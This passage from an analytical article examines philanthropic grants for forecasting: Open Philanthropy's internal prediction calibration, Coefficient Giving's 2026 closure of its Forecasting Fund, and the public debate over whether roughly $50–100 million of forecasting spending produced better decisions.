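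The argument that the sums were modest is the strongest of these, because AI companies spend vastly more on the same models. But it is in tension with the team's hope that its tests of sound reasoning would start a "race to the top" among developers, which assumes that a small grant can change what large companies work on. FrontierMath had already shown that a nonprofit's benchmark could attract a leading developer. If a test of truthfulness could have that effect, a test of forecasting ability could too, and forecasting ability is useful for many purposes besides safety.

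### Forecasts about the funder's own grants

Tereick confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made earlier forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions. His team also ran the organisation's internal forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to state the predictions implicit in their decisions and check them later.

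According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the internal write-up for a proposed grant has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. For example, one investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Investigators later mark their predictions true or false, usually when the grant comes up for renewal. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had marked 743 true or false.

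The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning events given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. The exception was the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. If five came true, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 4% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. In a later discussion, Prieto tried other tests, which also pointed weakly to overconfidence.

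The average Brier score was 0.217, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. The score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty was 0.25, because about half of the predicted events happened. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Prieto put it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, and calibration error was only about 0.004. Investigators' confidence was roughly right, but they weren't very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto suggested this was because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. He doubted that more accurate forecasts would be worth the extra time.

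A resolution of 0.037 is still useful. A signal that is right 69% of the time about events with a 50% chance would have the same resolution, so these quick guesses are about as informative as the hypothetical 70% study of timelines. Like that study, they can improve a choice between two grants that look almost equally good, but they will rarely change any other decision.

The real figure may be lower, because investigators scored their own predictions and could be generous when the outcome was ambiguous. Some predictions were about their own future behaviour, such as an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant, so investigators could influence the outcome. The 743 scored predictions were also not a random sample.

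Open Philanthropy published how accurate these forecasts were, but not how often they changed a grant. When GiveWell, which recommends charities and makes grants, bought forecasts from Good Judgment, it predicted a 20% chance that they would change at least one grant decision by March 2026. At those odds, and if the forecasts had no other use, a changed decision would have to be worth at least five times their price to justify buying them. Coefficient Giving could have made a similar prediction for each forecasting grant meant to inform its own staff.

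### The closure

On February 25, 2026, 19 days after the deadline for proposals, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It promised to evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced, and it gave no new total. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on advanced AI.

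Coefficient Giving has given no public reason for the closure. It had advertised the request for proposals only ten weeks before, so the staff who wrote it probably did not expect the fund to close. The fund's leaders may have concluded that forecasting was worth less than direct work on AI risk. They may also have wanted one team to choose all the AI grants, or had a practical problem such as staffing. Only the first reason would reflect a judgement about the value of forecasting. The programme lasted a little over two years, well short of the five to ten that Tereick had mentioned in 2024.

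Forecasting remained eligible for funding under a separate Coefficient Giving call for courses, fellowships and events. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted on March 19 by a demography centre at the University of Washington, describes the call, which also covered the use of AI to help people reason well. A public argument about the value of forecasting grants followed the closure.

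### Competition with direct AI safety work

Staff of a separate forecasting fund compare projects mainly with one another, whereas a forecasting project in an AI fund has to be judged better than the best safety or policy project that would otherwise get the money. Lifland had made this comparison in 2024, and the closure means that staff have to make it in each decision.

Suppose the last dollar spent on AI safety does one unit of good, and five forecasting projects costing $2 million each would do 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 units per dollar. A separate forecasting fund with $10 million pays for all five and does 10.4 million units of good. A joint fund pays for only the first two and spends the other $6 million on safety, which does 12 million units in total, about 15% more.

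This example assumes that the AI fund counts all the benefits of each project. A forecasting tool might do 0.7 units of good per dollar for AI safety and 0.6 for pandemic preparedness. Its total of 1.3 is more than the last dollar spent on safety work achieves. But if the AI team counts only the first benefit and the biosecurity team only the second, both will reject it. A cross-cutting fund exists partly to prevent this.

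The AI programme funded Epoch, FRI's expert panel and ForecastBench, so work on AI progress can win grants there. Forecasting projects with less connection to AI are likely to lose the most from the change. The old programme could support work on global health, and its grants for Sage's tools and the Swift Centre's workshops would be harder to justify to a team focused on AI.

The AI fund's staff can judge better than a separate team whether a forecast would change their plans, because the plans are their own. But an AI fund has less reason than a separate forecasting programme to pay for research that could show its own budget is too large. The forecasting programme, for example, funded FRI's research when FRI was reporting that superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did.

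## The 2026 dispute over whether forecasting grants have paid off

In spring 2026, soon after Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, Marcus Abramovitch argued that funders should go much further in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. People who run, fund or use forecasting projects replied on both sites. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and had earned tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where people bet real money. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

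### Abramovitch's argument

Supporters of forecasting often ask how it could lead to better decisions. Abramovitch thinks they should instead start with a problem and then look for a tool that solves it. He compares forecasting with blockchain technology, whose enthusiasts also started with the tool. The published grant texts partly support his view. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to Metaculus was supposed to produce better tools for planning, but its text doesn't include any plan that needed them.

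He estimates that effective altruist sources have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he thinks that much money should have produced visible gains. Other causes have produced results such as hens freed from cages, AI bills that passed or nearly passed, and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He knows of hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He also thinks that if forecasts were useful, funders would mostly pay teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions. Instead they paid for platforms and tools, while private investors put billions into Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, where much of the betting is on sport.

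Funders could defend the early grants as hits-based giving, or backing many risky projects in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Abramovitch accepts that reasoning for a few grants, but it also requires funders to stop supporting projects that fail. He thinks the money kept coming because forecasting is fun and had become part of the community's culture. It lets people be right when others are wrong, and it feels productive, so people can spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and believe they have helped the world.

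This may explain why people spend their evenings on Manifold, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the grants were worthwhile, because people can enjoy useful work. It also fits poorly with the closure of the Forecasting Fund, since a funder attached to forecasting as a custom would probably have kept the fund open.

Whether a lack of visible gains justifies ending funding depends on how visible success would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder first thought forecasting had a 20% chance of being a hit, and that a hit had an 80% chance of producing public results by now. Finding no such results should lower the 20% to about 5%. But if most successes happen inside companies and governments, so that a hit had only a 30% chance of producing public results, the 20% should fall only to about 15%.

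### Checking the $100 million

Abramovitch did not publish an itemised total. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, had received millions of dollars. When someone from the centre denied it, he said he had added up figures from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and promised a correction. The centre's published grant from the forecasting programme is $200,000. He also wrote that the toolmaker Sage had received millions, but the published figure is $550,000. He said Metaculus receives millions a year, which is about right.

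The published grants reach his total only under a broad definition of forecasting:

| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, to November 2025 | $44.0 million | $44.0 million |
| Its other grants to FRI, Metaculus, Hypermind and AI Impacts | $3.6 million | $47.6 million |
| Other funders' grants to Metaculus and AI Impacts | $0.9 million | $48.5 million |
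| Investment in Manifold, by Abramovitch's estimate | $6.0 million | $54.5 million |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch, to March 2026 | $24.5 million | $79.0 million |
| The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research on AI trends | $3.6 million | $82.6 million |
| Grants for AI benchmarks, except those to FRI and Metaculus | $24.4 million | $107.0 million |

The first two rows may overlap slightly, and unlisted grants from 2025 could add as much as $4.6 million. Even so, the total for judgmental forecasting is about half of what Abramovitch claimed. To come near $100 million, he has to include either Epoch, which measures AI progress, and most of the money for AI benchmarks, which went mainly to university researchers, or about $45 million in other grants not in the table, such as those from the charity Founders Pledge. In the LessWrong discussion, Abramovitch raised his total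 to about $125 million. Reaching that figure would take at least another $18 million even under the broad definition.

He also told Eli Lifland that he mostly meant forecasting in Tetlock's style, and told someone else that he wanted to single out prediction markets and judgmental forecasting. His criticism therefore applies to roughly $50 million of spending, and the larger figure makes the lack of results look worse than it is. About $6 million of the $50 million was also probably unspent when he wrote, because FRI's $10.1 million grant of February 2025 covers three years.

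A similar ambiguity explains a disagreement about yearly spending. One commenter estimated it at perhaps $10 million within AI and long-term causes, while Abramovitch put it closer to $25 million. The forecasting programme awarded about $9 million a year from 2021 to 2025. Including the 2025 grants to Epoch and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brings the figure to about $25 million, so both estimates could be right, depending on whether those grants are counted.

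The time spent on forecasting, which Abramovitch estimated at thousands of person-years, might matter more than the money. At $50,000 a year, 1,000 person-years would be worth $50 million, as much as all the grants for judgmental forecasting. But 1,000 person-years also equals 10,000 people spending 200 hours each, and he gave no count of users or hours. Much of that time would presumably have gone to other hobbies otherwise.

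### Measurement bodies and think tanks as the comparison

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, objected to the comparison with malaria nets. He thinks forecasting research is more like the work of measurement bodies, such as Epoch and the statistics website Our World in Data, and of think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many people benefit slightly from such work, but few can name a decision it changed. He argued that because governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on understanding the subject better.

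FRI and Epoch are similar in size. FRI's current grant provides about $3.4 million a year, and Epoch spent $5 million in 2025. But Rosenberg also said that most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him. If nobody knows what think tanks achieve, the comparison doesn't show that FRI is good value.

Abramovitch replied that measuring diffuse benefits is difficult but possible. Our World in Data could count how often people cite it and how often they use it to look things up. FRI could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI made that change. One example is the request for AI benchmarks that FRI's 2022 tournament partly inspired. If the request made $25 million of grants do 5% more good, the gain would be $1.25 million, and if the tournament made the request 20 percentage points more likely, FRI's share would be $250,000. Both percentages are invented,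 but the people who wrote the request could supply better ones.

FRI has targets for prominent citations, which Rosenberg offered as one public measure of its influence. Citations are easy to count but may not reflect influence on policy. The AI Impacts surveys were cited around the world, but no government visibly changed a policy because of them.

### Four kinds of forecasting investment

A Founders Pledge employee who had investigated one of its forecasting grants thought the debate was mixing up four kinds of spending:

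- research on accuracy, including new forecasting techniques
- spreading the practice, for example through new platforms
- building the capacity to forecast inside influential institutions
- public goods, meaning organisations whose forecasts many people find useful

The employee, who is also a superforecaster, shared much of Abramovitch's scepticism but thought that each kind of work should be judged separately and that it was too early to tell whether the work had been useful.

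The employee was harshest about accuracy, and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. The earlier example of a funder choosing between two portfolios supports this. A two-point error changes that funder's choice only if the true probability is within two points of the 42% threshold. Even then, the funder loses at most 2.4 units, when either portfolio is worth about 65. Yet FRI's two large grants were mainly for research on methods.

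The best defence of accuracy research came from Eva Vivalt, an economist behind the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. In her team's work, averaging several people's forecasts removed about 60% of the squared error, and further adjustments removed about 60% of the rest, leaving about 16% of the original error. Averaging five forecasts was enough to get much of the gain from averaging. Abramovitch had suggested simply asking three smart people, and Vivalt replied that this is also forecasting, which research can improve.

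Vivalt uses forecasts to decide how many participants an experiment needs. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so researchers who expect an effect twice as large as the real one recruit only a quarter of the people they need. A better forecast therefore leads to a better choice of sample size. But her platform had received little effective altruist money, so its success is more an example of what those funders could support than of what they did support.

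The employee thought the best case was for grants that build capacity. Founders Pledge had funded a new forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Nearly everyone the employee interviewed about that grant saw accurate forecasts as almost a side effect and thought the main benefits came from writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and making people's judgments comparable. If so, a funder would need to judge the grant by whether the institution's decisions improved, not by accuracy scores.

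The Swift Centre's representative also thought that funders had spent too much on platforms and research and too little on work with decision-makers. The forecasting programme's published grants fit that view, unless the $8.0 million for ARLIS counts as work with decision-makers.

The Swift Centre earns most of its money from clients, and its representative said it was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy. Paying clients are good evidence of demand, but they also make grants less necessary. Vivalt said a grant would still help where an institution might use forecasts in its work but has no mandate to pay for them.

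The clearest example of someone using forecasts as a public good to make a decision was Oliver Habryka, who runs the Lighthaven conference venue in California. He used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating the venue and to decide how many emergency bags to keep. Abramovitch called this interesting, but it did not change his mind.

A trader in the same discussion gave a reason to set the threshold low. People who bet on nuclear war can't enjoy their winnings if it destroys civilisation, so they will pay less for the bet than the true probability justifies. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 10%, and a quarter of such attacks would make money worthless, the break-even price is 7.7%. Habryka would therefore have to evacuate at a market price of 7.7% to act on a real risk of 10%.

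One venue's evacuation plan can't justify a platform by itself. Abramovitch estimated that Manifold had cost about $6,000 per daily user, implying about 1,000 users a day, and that $5,000 can save a child's life. A defender guessed that investment in Manifold was closer to $2 million and thought hundreds of thousands of people had learned to think a little more concretely, but had not measured the benefit.

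### Talent and common knowledge

Some of those who replied valued forecasting for the people it brings in. Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and Peter Wildeford founded two research organisations. Abramovitch suspected that able people do well at forecasting and would have succeeded without it. He asked whether anyone had given them opportunities because of their forecasts.

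One person, a lawyer, answered that he could not have worked with Epoch, where he co-wrote a report on robot production, without his record on Metaculus. Abramovitch objected that this was a forecasting job, and the lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection. Bridgewater, an investment firm, also pays for a contest on Metaculus and contacts entrants who do well, including students from universities where it doesn't usually recruit.

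Abramovitch thought fewer than 25 people had jobs because of forecasting success, and more realistically 5 to 10. If finding people were the only benefit, the $48.5 million of grants for judgmental forecasting would work out to about $2 million each for 25 people, or nearly $10 million each for five. Even $2 million could be a good price for finding someone who founds an important organisation, but a contest would probably find the same people for much less, because most of the grant money paid for research and software.

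Another claim is that forecasting brings donors into effective altruism. One defender knew of at least one additional giving pledge that it had led to and guessed that there had been a few dozen. If 36 people each gave 10% of an $80,000 income for 30 years, they would give about $8.6 million, which would more than cover the investment in Manifold but not the other grants.

Forecasting can also create common knowledge about who predicts well. An organiser of the 2025 and 2026 AI forecasting surveys said they were meant to show whether AI was moving faster than people expected and whose predictions were most accurate, not to inform decisions directly. The organiser spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, and others spent perhaps 20 to 60 hours, so its benefits need not be large to justify the effort. Even so, the organiser called the decision to run it borderline, and thought some readers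 had read too much into the rankings of individual forecasters on a few questions.

Open Philanthropy's spending on superforecasters also looks weakest on AI. FRI's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One critic asked why they had done so much worse than he had, and suspected that the selection had favoured people who reason from past cases and know little about AI. If so, the grants did add to knowledge about who predicts AI well, by showing that the superforecasters they funded were not the people to follow.

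### Vivalt's method

Vivalt proposed estimating the value of forecasts from the budgets they affect. A funder would ask how much an organisation spends, what share of the spending forecasts inform, and how far they change it:

Gain = budget × share informed × share moved × improvement in the money moved

Suppose an aid agency spends $2 billion a year (all figures are invented). Forecasts inform programmes that account for 3% of its budget, or $60 million. They move 10% of that, or $6 million, to projects that do 20% more good. The gain is worth $1.2 million a year, so a forecasting team costing $500,000 would pay for itself. If the forecasts moved only 3% of the $60 million, the gain would be $360,000, which is less than the team costs.

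The same rates give a rough test of the whole field. The $48.5 million is $9.7 million a year over five years, so forecasts would have to work this well for organisations that spend about $16 billion a year. Vivalt was confident that she and others could name interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year. She also expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with forecasts, so reaching 16% of that spending would be hard but conceivable.

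However, this calculation values a foundation's dollar and a government's dollar equally. A foundation that thinks its grants do ten times as much good per dollar as average government spending would need forecasts to work this well across $160 billion of spending, which is more than Vivalt's total.

Abramovitch distrusted estimates that multiply a small percentage by a big number, because people judge small percentages badly. Vivalt answered that her percentage was a share of real spending, which an organisation could track, rather than a probability. That makes her method much better than that of another defender, who claimed that forecasting probably reduces the likelihood of wars between states by 0.1% and valued this benefit at $1 billion a year. Nobody can observe a reduction that small, whereas an agency can list the programmes that used a forecast.

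### Interested defenders and the bar for AI grants

Abramovitch warned Rosenberg that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Rosenberg and the Swift Centre's representative earn their living from forecasting, while Vivalt said that nobody pays her for it. A financial interest is a good reason to discount claims that nobody else can check, but it matters less for those that outsiders can partly check, such as the tournament's influence on the benchmark request.

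FRI has shown its confidential case studies mainly to its funders, who assess their value. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the evidence himself. Funders can reasonably assess evidence in private, but outsiders then see only what the funder does next. FRI's larger grant in 2025 and the fund's closure a year later suggest different things about the evidence's value.

One commenter observed that Rosenberg's reply would be mostly empty without its AI examples, and concluded that FRI's work should compete with everything else in the AI safety budget. Rosenberg largely agreed, since most of FRI's funding has gone to AI projects. He argued that the budget should cover measuring AI alongside governance and technical research, because measurement helps people in those areas make good choices. This is the cross-cutting argument applied only to AI safety, and it still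 needs examples of governance or research grants that changed as a result.

Another commenter pointed out that most forecasting money would otherwise have gone to AI and long-term causes, so malaria nets are not the relevant alternative. A third noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes included no tangible advance in technical AI safety. Much AI safety research would also fail a test based on visible results. Forecasting therefore has to have a higher expected value than such research, whose expected value is also uncertain.

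The best example outside AI concerned animal welfare. One commenter thought that research on how hard it would be to grow meat from cells had plausibly led funders to spend millions better, for instance on cage-free campaigns. Another doubted that the research had moved beliefs in the right direction. A third asked how much time leaders of charities outside AI had spent looking for forecasts that would help them. Forecasting may have little to offer these leaders if they have looked hard and found nothing, but nobody has really tested that if they haven't looked.

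### Past grants and the next dollar

The public evidence supports Abramovitch's view of the average value of past judgmental forecasting grants. The decisions that outsiders can trace to them, mainly the benchmark request and an evacuation plan, are worth far less than the roughly $50 million spent. Only the confidential work could change this conclusion.

Further grants could be worthwhile even if past ones were not. One commenter supposed that $100 million had produced $10 million of value and that another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The extra money would then be worth spending, even though the programme as a whole would still have cost more than it produced.

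A grant can also break even overall when most of the money returns less than it costs. The Swift Centre's representative thought hundreds of thousands of dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms like Metaculus, which has received millions. Suppose the first $500,000 a year produces $2 million of value and the next $2.5 million produces $1 million. The grant breaks even, but the last $2.5 million returns only 40 cents on the dollar, so the funder should cut most of the grant and keep the platform.

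Abramovitch replied to the first commenter that failing companies always claim to need only better marketing, while useful products such as chatbots spread quickly. The commenter had already mentioned seat belts and childproof medicine caps, which needed long campaigns, but engineers could show in crash tests that seat belts worked. Forecasters have shown that they can produce accurate probabilities, but there is much less evidence that institutions make better decisions when they have them.

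Cheap AI forecasts could change the value of future grants. Rosenberg expects them to let officials ask their own questions and add confidential documents. Stewart wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had been excited by projections that AI would match superforecasters by June 2027, but became much less excited after realising that the top models on ForecastBench are given the human crowd's forecast. Abramovitch thought that if AI systems are going to use forecasts, they will also make them, so funders can wait. That is a good argument against funding more human forecasts now, but someone still has to test the AI forecasts.

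Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would directly address the gap. Economists have only recently begun to learn that forecasts can help them design experiments. Vivalt said that if they aren't using forecasts more in spring 2027 than in spring 2026, she would take that as evidence for Abramovitch's view.
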